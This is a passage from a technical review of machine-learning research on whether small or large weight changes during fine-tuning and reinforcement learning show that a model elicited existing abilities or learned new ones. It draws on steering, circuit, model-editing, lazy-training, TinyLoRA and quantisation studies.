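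On average this closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The two methods are easiest to compare where they started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training method | Test | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | School word problems | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
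| Imitation | School word problems | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | Harder mathematics | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Imitation | Harder mathematics | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

The group ran controls on two of the model pairs. Steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than no steering, and choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the group steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens, so the steering can't have determined the solutions word by word.

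Venhoff and colleagues infer that a model trained with reinforcement learning mainly learns when to use steps it could already perform. Their experiment is better evidence that the base model could perform the steps than that the whole improvement is elicitation. The researchers still relied on the reasoning model to determine when to steer and with which vector, and the base model may have lacked the ability to tell when to check a result. The vectors could also have added some new information, since the researchers trained them to predict the reasoning model's next token. The low figures for models trained by imitation may mean that those models learned new steps, or only that the researchers failed to find good vectors, as they acknowledge.

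How much steering recovers also depends on how answers are scored. Du and colleagues steered the base model by adding to its activations the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% that the model reached after reinforcement learning. But the share of correct answers regardless of format rose only modestly, so the steering had mainly reproduced the improvement in format.

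### New heads

Some circuit studies do report new components. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared the circuits of base models and reasoning models on competition mathematics. After training on another model's reasoning, the circuit kept about two thirds of the base circuit's attention heads and gained many new ones. Reinforcement learning added fewer heads, and these entered and left the circuit during training.

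A "new" head here is one that was not in the base model's circuit, though it already existed in the base model and may have been doing other work. Park and colleagues built each circuit from text in that model's own style. The base model's text began with phrases like "To determine" and the reasoning model's with "Okay, so I have this problem". Some heads may have appeared in the reasoning model's circuit only because the text was different.

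Switching off the new heads gave mixed results. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the score on one 30-question competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question, and the score on another fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In a model with 7 billion weights, the score on the first competition rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. These results are weak evidence that the new heads cause the models' improvement in reasoning.

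### Rewired connections

Prakash and colleagues chose a task that the base model could already do fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that fine-tuning on such a task is bound to look like reuse, and chose arithmetic tasks that their base models did badly. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on sums with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences.

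They tracked the circuit through training and found that its components stayed much the same, while its connections changed two to three times as much as the components did. They concluded that fine-tuning had mainly rewired existing components.

Part of that ratio comes from how they counted. They kept the 5% of connections with the highest estimated importance, and counted a component as part of the circuit if any of its connections was kept. A model with 24 layers of 16 heads has about 400 components and at least 80,000 possible connections, so its circuit has at least 4,000 connections. A typical component could therefore lose most of its connections and still count as unchanged. The base model's circuit is also hard to interpret. It reproduced the model's behaviour fairly accurately, but the model mostly gave wrong answers, so this was hardly a circuit for addition.

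A practical test gives some further evidence that the changed connections matter. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model again using small add-ons, which they made larger in the five layers where connections had changed most. Accuracy on the sums reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On multiplication and division, the advantage was only half a percentage point.

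"Rewiring" is also a matter of degree. In a transformer, every component can in principle use the output of every earlier one, so fine-tuning produces a "new" connection by making a weak one strong enough to pass a threshold. Whether a connection counts as new therefore depends partly on where the researcher sets the threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The base model solved 0.9% of them, and fine-tuning with add-ons raised this to between 60% and 67%. Of the 100 most important connections in the two-step circuit, 69 were also among the top 100 when the researchers merged the circuits for the separate steps. By comparison, the circuits for addition and multiplication shared only 51 of their top 100. The change could be called elicitation based on the circuit's components, or new learning based on its connections.

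The base model got 18% of sums and 40% of multiplications and divisions right. If it had combined the two steps without further loss, it would have solved about 7% of the two-step problems, but it solved only 0.9%. The comparison is rough because the number ranges may not match exactly, but it suggests that the base model was unreliable at each step and also bad at using the result of one in the next. Fine-tuning must have improved both. A more direct test would be to patch the correct result of the first step into the base model and measure how often it completes the second.

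## Whether a small change means that nothing new was learned

Circuit comparisons cover one task at a time, so claims about a whole model usually rest on a similarity score, a distance or a count of changed weights. The small-change argument needs two assumptions to conclude from such a number that nothing new was learned. Step 2 assumes that a small measured change means the network's internal computation changed little. Step 3 assumes that if the computation changed little, the new performance relies on what was already in the network. Both assumptions have clear counterexamples. Defenders of the argument have reasonable replies, but these work best for a version that limits the information in an update instead of its size.

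### Small edits that add something new

Step 2 often fails because of how the change is measured. Adding a feature to ten equal directions leaves CKA at 0.988, an update can be a 3% change by one norm and a 100% change by another, and rounding makes changed weights look unchanged. But it can also fail when researchers know exactly which weights they changed.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wrote single invented facts into GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They first looked for where the model recalls facts. They scrambled the subject's name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which made "Seattle" less likely, and then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring a single activation in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, recovered on average nearly half of the lost probability. Most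 of this effect came from the MLP blocks.

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table. The incoming vector k for a subject is the key, and the output Wk is the stored value. To move Pierre Curie's work from physics to medicine, they took the average key for "Pierre Curie" over several contexts and searched for a value v that would make the later layers answer "medicine". The new matrix is

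W′ = W + (v − Wk) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C describes how keys are distributed in Wikipedia text. When the incoming vector is k, the fraction cancels and the output is exactly v. For any other key z, the edit adds an amount proportional to kᵀC⁻¹z, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps this small for typical text.

The group tested 7,500 such edits, each replacing a true answer with a false one:

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
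|---|---|---|
| False answer more likely than the true one, original wording | 22.2% | 100.0% |
| False answer more likely than the true one, other wordings | 24.7% | 96.4% |
| Similar subjects keep their true answer | 78.1% | 75.4% |

After the edit about Curie, the model also wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edited matrix has about 10 million weights, so more than 99% of the model's weights are unchanged, and the update has rank one. The change is tiny by most of the usual measures, but the model now gives an answer that contradicts its pretraining.

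A defender could reply that the model has only learned to repeat a phrase, and this is partly true. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model associates with the Space Needle doesn't change what it names as Seattle's landmark. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a later method of the same type on a model with 70 billion weights. The implanted facts mostly failed to carry over to related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after an edit about the temperature for baking cakes, and they didn't hold up when the researchers challenged the model.

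In the same study, however, fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents mixed with the same number of web texts implanted facts much more deeply. The researchers trained only LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix and so confine the update to a few directions. The new beliefs affected the model's estimates of related quantities and usually survived a debate, except when they contradicted basic knowledge such as the law of gravity. An update with few directions can therefore add knowledge that behaves much like the knowledge from pretraining. This doesn't establish that an update that moves the weights only a short distance can do the same, because a low-rank update can still move them far.

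A better reply is that ROME changed the computation for only one subject, so the computation changed little overall. This is true if "overall" means averaged over inputs, most of which have nothing to do with Pierre Curie. But the average change can be very close to zero even when the few relevant prompts get a completely new answer, so step 3 no longer follows.

### Skills in a fraction of a percent of the weights

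The same thing can happen with whole skills. In Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, inspected small trained networks and wrote programs that calculated new values for some of their weights, without gradient descent. The share of weights that changed varied a great deal:

| New skill | Weights changed | Share of the network | Score on the new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
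| Using a new verb in familiar commands | 257 | about 0.03% | from 0% to 99.8% |
| Recognising noisy photographs, ten classes | 3,846 | 0.10% | from 36% to about 68% |
| Recognising noisy photographs, 1,000 classes | 2,152,928 | 18% | up 10.7 points |

The 0.03% is an estimate based on the roughly 800,000 weights in a transformer with four layers of width 128. In another experiment, the program changed 21,482 weights of a network that steers a simulated agent. The agent had never picked anything up before the edit, but afterward it did so in 98.4% of episodes.

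In the ten-class image network, the program found that noise shifts activations in a particular direction. It rewrote pairs of nearly idle neurons in three layers so that they detect this shift and subtract it. The main detector switched on for 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones. On average, the edit moved the activations of noisy patches by 5.02 and those of clean patches by 0.05, so measuring similarity on clean photographs would have shown almost no change. Removing all the detectors returned the network to its original accuracy.

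These skills build on old ones. To teach the new verb, "jump", the program set its vector to the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run" and gave it its own output. The network could already combine verbs with other words, so the edit only had to add one word, and much of the improvement is elicitation. The noise correction is harder to describe as elicitation because, although the network could already recognise clean photographs, it contained no such correction until the program built one.

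The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues used gradient descent to train the same weights that the noise program had changed, the net gain was 3.6 points, compared with 31.8 for the program. Small changes can therefore add a skill, but fine-tuning may rarely produce such changes.

### Short updates can affect many other inputs

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, even a very small update must change a model's behaviour elsewhere.

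The simplest case is a model whose output is a weighted sum of 10,000 features, with weights of about 1. Suppose every feature equals 1 in a training example, and the output for that example needs to rise by 1. The shortest update that does this adds 0.0001 to every weight, a relative distance of 0.01%. If another input has half of the features equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, its output rises by 0.5. Penalising distance wouldn't prevent this, because the update is already the shortest that fits the training example.

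For more general networks, their bound is

average squared change on other inputs ≥ c · (γ · e / σ)²,

where c is a constant and e is the initial error on the training examples. The outputs' greatest sensitivity to the weights on those examples is σ. The overlap, γ, measures how strongly the weight directions that matter for the training examples also affect other inputs. In the example with 10,000 features, γ is 50 and σ is 100, which gives the factor of one half. High sensitivity allows a shorter update, but if the other inputs are just as sensitive, they change just as much.

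The proof assumes squared error, few training examples and weights that stay close to their starting values. Its result also gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because γ depends on the direction that affects other inputs least. Language models normally train with a different loss, and Awasthi and colleagues ran their experiments on linear and simple nonlinear models. The result is compatible with ROME, which deliberately uses a direction with little effect on other text. The proof shows that a short distance does not guarantee that behaviour changed only where the training data required it.

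### Learning while the weights hardly move

Even if step 2 holds and a network's activations are almost the same after training, step 3 can fail. The clearest counterexample is a network that starts from random weights.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, studied how such a network can learn a task while its weights hardly move. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, whose output is the sum of their contributions divided by √m. At first the contributions are random and largely cancel. If training moves every neuron's weights by a small amount δ in whichever direction raises the output, the changes add up instead of cancelling, and the output rises by about

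m · δ / √m = √m · δ.

Raising the output by 1 therefore requires each neuron to move by only 1/√m, which is 0.001 for a million neurons. If the weights started at a size of about 1, the relative distance is 0.1%, and the hidden layer's CKA with its random starting state is almost exactly 1.

With such small movements, a straight-line approximation describes the network well. If f(w) is the network's output with weights w, and w₀ are the starting weights, the linearised network is

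f̄(w) = f(w₀) + Df(w₀) · (w − w₀),

where Df(w₀) lists how quickly the output changes with each weight at the start. Each entry is a function of the input, and the random starting weights fix what that function is. Training only decides how much of each function to add to the output. Chizat and colleagues call training "lazy" when the real network and the linearised one stay close together until the end.

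Whether training is lazy depends on the scale of the network's output, not on width alone. If the network divides the sum over its m hidden neurons by m instead of √m, each neuron has to move by about 1, and the hidden layer changes substantially. Chizat and colleagues prove that, for almost any model trainable by gradient descent, if the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α over a fixed training time.

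The random network starts at chance, and the training examples supply everything that distinguishes this task from any other. But a researcher who compared the network before and after training would find tiny differences on every measure, and would have to conclude from the small-change argument that the result was elicitation, meaning that the network could already do the task.

Lazy training can generalize worse than ordinary training. In one experiment, a network with three neurons generated the correct answers. Ordinary training aligned the learner's neurons with those three, whereas lazy training fitted the examples without finding them and did worse on new inputs. Convolutional image networks also lost accuracy as their training became lazier, until they were no better than some classical linear methods. Lazy training is therefore unlikely to explain why deep networks work so well.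 Fine-tuning on a few examples may be closer to lazy training, since pretrained weights need less correction. Lazy networks do still learn something, which is enough to refute the claim that a small change means nothing new was learned.

### Were the features already there?

The natural reply is that some weighted sum of the random network's functions already gave the right answers, and training only found the weights. Jain and colleagues' linear-readout definition of a capability supports this reply.

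In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the input and output layers. With a width of 1,024, these networks were 100% accurate at four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before any training.

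If an ability counts as present whenever some weighted sum of a network's fixed functions produces it, calling it "present" is not very informative. Reversing the sign of every weight in a sum that gives the right answers produces the wrong ones, so the same random network would have both the ability to recognise balanced parentheses and the ability to misjudge every case. Chizat and colleagues also show that a network with enough weights can fit any labels in the lazy regime, so even memorising a random list would count as elicitation.

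Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, froze small language models and trained LoRA adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If the trained model can encode a sequence in fewer bits than that, the adapter must have stored the difference.

An adapter trained to memorize sequences stored 2.96 bits per trained weight on a pretrained network and 3.23 on a random one. In both cases, one extra trained number scaled the outputs. Without it, the random network couldn't make confident predictions and its figure fell to 0.71. The sequences were unrelated to how the frozen layers' weights had been set, so those layers can't have contained them already. The adapter could still use the layers to store and reproduce the sequences.

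Zhong and Andreas's random transformers mastered addition but could memorise only 4.5% of an arbitrary table, compared with 80.5% for fully trained networks. They also depended on width. At a width of 16, the random version scored 1.3% on a simple kind of addition and the fully trained version 97.2%. A wide random network offers many functions, and some tasks need only a short set of instructions for choosing among them, whereas every entry in an arbitrary table has to come from the training data. To judge whether a network learned something new, it might therefore be more sensible to ask how much information the training had to supply, and whether the update had room for it.

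### How much fits in a small fraction of a large model

A small fraction of a very large model's weights can still have a lot of capacity. Mukherjee and colleagues counted 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion weights as changed. That is about 94 billion weights, more than ten times the number in a mid-sized language model.

Several groups have estimated how much a network can store per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences until they could hold no more, and arrived at about 3.6 bits. An earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites, is about 2 bits, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 in a different family of transformers. Multiplying these figures by 94 billion gives:

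| Estimate | Bits per weight | Room in the changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 9 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 23 gigabytes |
| Morris and colleagues (2025) | 3.6 | 42 gigabytes |

The text of a novel takes up about a megabyte, so even the lowest figure equals thousands of novels. Most of the estimates come from training whole networks, but Tan and colleagues measured similar values for updates to a small pretrained model: 3.95 bits per weight for full fine-tuning and 2.0 to 3.4 for LoRA.

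These figures describe what the changed weights could hold, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost certainly learned far less. The experiments trained small models to memorise as much as possible over long runs, whereas reinforcement learning moves most weights only slightly. The reward also sets a much tighter limit on what the model could learn. A program that marks each answer right or wrong supplies at most one bit per answer. If each of the model's roughly 8,000 training steps scored 10,000 answers, the rewards would total at most 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, about a thousandth of the lowest figure in the table. The share of unchanged weights is not a good reason to think that reinforcement learning adds little information, although there are other good reasons to think so.

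Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same adapter on a small chat model. On three-digit addition, both raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. The researchers also planted secrets in another training set, such as a two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model guessed the right answer at most 10 times in 1,536 attempts during reinforcement learning, so it received hardly any reward.

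This experiment is much better evidence than a count of changed weights for the claim that reinforcement learning tends to work with what a model already produces. But it covers only one small model and two artificial tasks, and a model that guessed the codes more often might have learned them.

### Limiting information instead of distance

The small-change argument becomes much stronger if researchers restrict the information that fine-tuning can add. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did this with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W to

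W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V contain the strongest singular directions of W and their singular values. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many weight matrices can share the same few numbers.

The group used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7.6 billion weights:

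| Numbers trained | School word problems | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

Training only thirteen parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from full training. In a separate experiment on the school word problems, the model's score rose from 76% to 91%. The table gives a different score for the untrained model because it uses another group's measurements. The gain on these problems is therefore either 15 points or less than 4, depending on which untrained score is used.

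Each number takes up 16 bits, so the whole update is 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Starting from a given base model, training can therefore produce at most 2²⁰⁸ different models, whatever the training data contain. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide the answers to N yes/no questions. The chance that any of those models answers all of them correctly is at most

2²⁰⁸ / 2ᴺ = 2^(208 − N).

For 250 questions, this is less than one in four trillion. At 26 bytes, the length of the text "Work slowly and show steps", the update is too small to store the solutions to thousands of problems, let alone English or arithmetic.

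Apart from the 13 numbers in the TinyLoRA update, everything the model needs to solve the problems must come from the base model or from the recipe for placing those numbers. The recipe is the same for every task and contains nothing about mathematics. Choosing the best of seven learning rates adds less than three bits. So nearly all the information behind the new scores was in place before fine-tuning, however far the weights moved. Because the matrices share the 13 numbers, the update can change nearly every weight in them and still contain only 26 bytes.

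The same limit makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the scores. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to calculate how well a model's training results must carry over to new problems. In a simple version of such a bound, with b bits in the update and n training problems, the gap between training and test accuracy is, with 95% probability, at most

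√((b · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

For 208 bits and the 7,500 school word problems, the bound is about 10 percentage points. It does not hold if the base model saw the problems in pretraining, as some researchers suspect of Qwen models.

Other results also suggest that the ability came from the base model. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) compares LoRA adapters of the same rank on a pretrained language model and on a randomly initialised copy. The pretrained model did far better because of what it had learned in pretraining. Those adapters were much larger than 26 bytes, so the same comparison with 13 trained parameters would be more convincing.

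### What the information limit leaves open

A small change can still hold a small piece of new knowledge. Meng and colleagues' invented facts used 749 different answers, so specifying the right one takes less than 10 bits. Specifying an arbitrary cipher that swaps the 26 letters of the alphabet takes 88 bits, and nobody could elicit a particular cipher from a model that had never seen it. In principle 13 trained numbers could hold either the fact or the cipher, but at the usual 2 to 4 bits per number they would hold only the fact. Ruling out new learning requires knowing how many bits the ability would take to specify, and nobody knows this for mathematical reasoning.

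The limit also doesn't show that the base model could have used its knowledge without the update. A very short addition can supply the one thing that was missing. The 257 weights in WeightCode contain about a kilobyte, but they took the network from no correct commands to nearly all of them. In the ten-step proof example, the fine-tuned model might likewise get almost all its information from pretraining and still do something the base model would practically never have done. By Li and Liu's budget-based definition, that could count as a new capability.

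We also don't know what the 13 numbers did. Morris and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. *Tina* (2025) similarly proposes that larger adapters mainly teach a model the format of good reasoning. Both hypotheses are plausible, but neither follows from the size of the update.

The result shows that reaching a given score takes little new information, but ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all 7.6 billion weights, could reach the same score and also learn much else. The evidence so far covers only mathematics. Finding out whether a tiny update works for another task requires training one and testing it.

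If a small update fails, that doesn't prove that the task requires new learning. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters raised the score on school word problems only from 76% to 83%, and the best results needed at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues think this is because imitation makes a model store every detail of the worked solutions, including wording irrelevant to the answer. A model might therefore need a large update to learn from those solutions even if it could already do the mathematics.

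## Whether a large change means that something new was learned

The large-change argument can fail at step 2, because a large measured change may not mean that the internal computation changed much, or at step 3, because a computation that did change may still rely on what was already in the network. In extreme counterexamples to step 2, a network's weights can move any distance without changing any output.

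### Different weights, same outputs

Suppose a network has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The neuron applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If both weights are 2, an input of 3 becomes 6 at the neuron and 12 at the output. If the first weight is then multiplied by ten and the second divided by ten, the neuron's value becomes 60, and the output is 0.2 × 60, which is still 12. The output stays the same for every other input too, because multiplying a number by ten multiplies its ReLU by ten.

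The weights have gone from (2, 2) to (20, 0.2), so the update is (18, −1.8) and the relative distance is

√(18² + 1.8²) / √(2² + 2²) = 18.1 / 2.83 ≈ 6.4,

or 640%. By comparison, none of Radiya-Dixit and Wang's fine-tuned BERT models moved more than about 8%. Two full-sized layers with equal norms would give the same 640%. CKA between the old and new hidden layers would still be exactly 1.

Few language models use plain ReLU, but they allow similar changes. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists six transformations that disguise a model while preserving its outputs, and one of them rescales the MLP matrices. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe several broader families:

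- **Reordering neurons:** an MLP block computes W₂·φ(W₁x), where φ acts on each neuron separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the result the same.
- **Remixing inside an attention head:** two of a head's matrices affect the model only through their product, W_Q·W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, one can multiply W_Q by A and W_Kᵀ by A⁻¹, and the two cancel.
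- **Rotating the space between layers:** in many transformers, one can rotate the activations that pass from layer to layer, as long as every matrix that reads or writes them rotates to match.

Randomly reordering a large matrix leaves it nearly perpendicular to the original, at a relative distance of about 141%. Zhang and colleagues permuted the columns of the weight matrices in three language models and found a cosine of 0.0000 between the old and new weights, with CKA at 1.0000. Their shuffle apparently also scrambled the order of the output scores, since the similarity between outputs fell to zero too. If they had undone the shuffle in the next layer, the outputs would have stayed the same and the cosine would have been just as low.

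Misaligned weights can have the same effect as shuffled ones. In the same study, the cosine between Llama-2-7B and WizardMath was only 0.025, probably because WizardMath's developers added an entry to its vocabulary. That would shift the position of every later weight in the list, so the cosine would compare weights that don't correspond. Two other results suggest that fine-tuning changed the weights very little. A second comparison, which combines weights from the last two layers in a way that reordering does not affect, gave 0.9994, and Yu and colleagues found that the weights of such models usually move by less than 0.002.

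Theus and colleagues used these transformations to compare models that had started from different random weights. Averaging the weights of two such models normally gives a useless network, even if both do the same task well. After aligning the second model with the first, the researchers could move in a straight line between the two sets of weights with little or no rise in error, both for GPT-2 models and for image transformers. Much of the original distance between the models therefore came from how each had arranged its weights.

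Fine-tuning is unlikely to shuffle neurons, and it should cause little rescaling either. If moving the weights in some direction leaves the outputs the same, the error has no slope in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it. In the example with two weights of 2, the gradient points along (1, 1) or its opposite, which is perpendicular to (1, −1), the direction in which rescaling starts.

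This protection is incomplete, because Adam moves all weights by similar amounts. If the weights were 4 and 1, the gradient would point along (1, 4), but Adam's step would point roughly along (1, 1), which partly rescales the layers. Weights with no gradient can also move for other reasons, such as weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a ReLU neuron that is never active, whose outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the function. Exact symmetries probably account for little of the distance in ordinary fine-tuning, but because they exist, distance alone can't establish that the computation changed.

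### Rounding to 4 bits as a yardstick

Quantisation gives a more realistic standard for what counts as a large change. To save memory, developers often round a model's 16-bit weights to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values within each small group of weights. Rounding involves no training, so the model can't learn anything from it.

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, measure the rounding error in layer l by the square of the relative weight distance:

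tₗ² = ‖rounded weights − original weights‖² / ‖original weights‖².

They prove that, when these errors are small enough,

perplexity after rounding ≈ perplexity before + Σₗ αₗ tₗ².

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The constant αₗ expresses how sensitive the model is to errors in layer l.

Their method first mixes the weights so that they closely follow a bell curve. The textbook minimum of t² for rounding a bell curve to 16 values is about 0.0095, a relative distance of 9.7%. Rounding Llama 3.1 8B this way raised its perplexity from 5.61 to 6.14. Average accuracy on five common tests fell from 69.3% to 67.3%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 65.4% to 61.7%.

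These figures put fine-tuning and rounding on one scale. The distances for the two Llama-2-7B models are calculated from the cosines that Zhang and colleagues reported, assuming that fine-tuning left the overall size of the weights about the same.

| Change | Relative weight distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B into Vicuna | about 5.5% | A chat model |
| Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on finance | about 6.5% | A finance model |
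| The BERT model that moved farthest | about 8% | A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another |
| Rounding Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits | about 10% | Slightly worse performance |
| Reordering all the neurons in an MLP block | about 141% | Identical outputs |
| Rescaling two ReLU layers by ten | 640% | Identical outputs |

Rounding therefore moves the weights farther than any of these fine-tuning runs did, and the model still works nearly as well. Because the harm grows with the square of the distance, rounding error as large as Vicuna's update would raise Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity by only about 0.17, so a relative distance of 5% or 10% is not by itself evidence that a model learned anything.

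The comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning updates of this size are unimportant, because those updates are not random. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that the formula has no first-order term because it treats the original model as a minimum, where a small step in any direction makes almost no difference. The base model is not at a minimum for a task it hasn't been fine-tuned on, so a small step in the right direction can improve performance in proportion to its length, while random error of the same length reduces performance only in proportion to the length squared. Rounding error is also spread over many directions, so it lacks the concentrated effect that a rank-one update can have.

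Even rounding errors of equal size can have opposite effects on a particular behaviour. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a copy of the model with instructions to prefer pandas. The training data never mentioned pandas, but the fine-tuned models picked up the preference. The researchers then rounded the models to 4 bits with two standard methods, HQQ and NF4, whose errors differed in size by less than 4%. The table gives the probability that a model named the panda as its favourite animal, for two training runs and for control models trained on neutral number sequences:

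| Version | Panda-trained models | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 53.1% and 55.8% | 17.3% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 60.9% and 66.9% | 16.9% |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 27.9% and 29.5% | 18.1% |

Neither method uses any text, so the stronger preference under HQQ can't come from new information about pandas. Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, which kept each error's size the same. Depending on the shuffle, the gap between the panda-trained models and the controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size. The weights and the behaviour both changed a lot here without any learning.

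A preference picked up from numbers may be unusually fragile, since models trained openly on text about loving pandas stayed within a range about a fifth as wide.

### Distance that comes from the training recipe

Developers choose the learning rate and the length of training, and both affect how far the weights move, regardless of what the model learns. If the steps are purely random and reflect no pattern in the data, 1,000 of them at a learning rate of 0.00001 typically move a weight of size 0.016 by 2% of its size. At a rate of 0.0001 the figure is 20%, and four times as many steps would double that to 40%.

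Real training is less random, but BERT's distances and Zhu and colleagues' learning-rate test of sparsity suggest that the training recipe still explains much of the size of the weight change. Zhu and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights more than reinforcement learning did but performed worse.

They found a similar mismatch in PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its updates along a matrix's strongest directions. In reinforcement learning, PiSSA brought no obvious gain over ordinary LoRA. Forcing more movement in those directions, for instance with a higher learning rate, often made training unstable and led to an early collapse. Measurements of the collapsed model would show a large change, even though the model had lost abilities.

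A high learning rate can also make new learning possible, as it did in Jain and colleagues' letter-counting networks. So a large weight distance may come from learning or from weight changes that added nothing new, and researchers need other evidence to tell which.

In practice, large distances often accompany new learning. Code Llama moved unusually far from Llama 2, and it very probably learned a lot about programming. But its training data, 500 billion tokens of mostly new code, already supports that conclusion, and the distance adds little further evidence.

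### Rearranging what the model already knew

Step 3 can fail even when the computation changed. The base model may already have contained the information that a task needs, in a form that its output layer couldn't use. The standard check is a frozen probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations of the unchanged base model. If the probe does as well as the fine-tuned model, the task did not need new information in the layers below.

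*Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with a probe trained on the frozen base model, using ten image-recognition tests. Full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on images like those in the training set, but about 7 points less accurate on images from other sources, such as sketches instead of photographs. The base model's features therefore separated the classes nearly as well before fine-tuning changed them, and the changes lowered accuracy on unfamiliar images.

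Some of the reshaping happened because the new output layer starts with random weights. The first corrections to the layers below pass through it, so those layers adapt to arbitrary numbers. When the group trained the output layer first and everything else afterwards, accuracy on the unfamiliar images was about 10 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

A change of this kind can produce a very low similarity score. Stretching one of ten equal directions produced such a score, although a linear probe could recover exactly the same information before and after. The evidence from Griffiths and Musolesi's language models is more mixed, since their frozen layers could account for only about half of the gain.

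*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* uses the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to the activations of earlier layers and checks whether the right answer comes out. After fine-tuning, these answers improved, mostly in the later layers. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning increases the amount of task information in each layer. But the logit lens detects only information that the output layer can decode, so the same result would appear if fine-tuning had converted existing information into a form that layer can decode. A probe trained on the base model's activations could separate the two explanations.

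Researchers can also train a probe on the base model and apply it, without retraining, to the fine-tuned one. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones, using activations from the eighteenth layer of Llama-2-7B. It was about 80% accurate on fine-tuned versions, including one trained on another 13 billion tokens, but close to chance (50%) on unrelated models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning kept the distinction in the same place. Failure would have been harder to interpret, because rotating the activations would break the classifier without removing any information.

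### Changes in one place, performance in another

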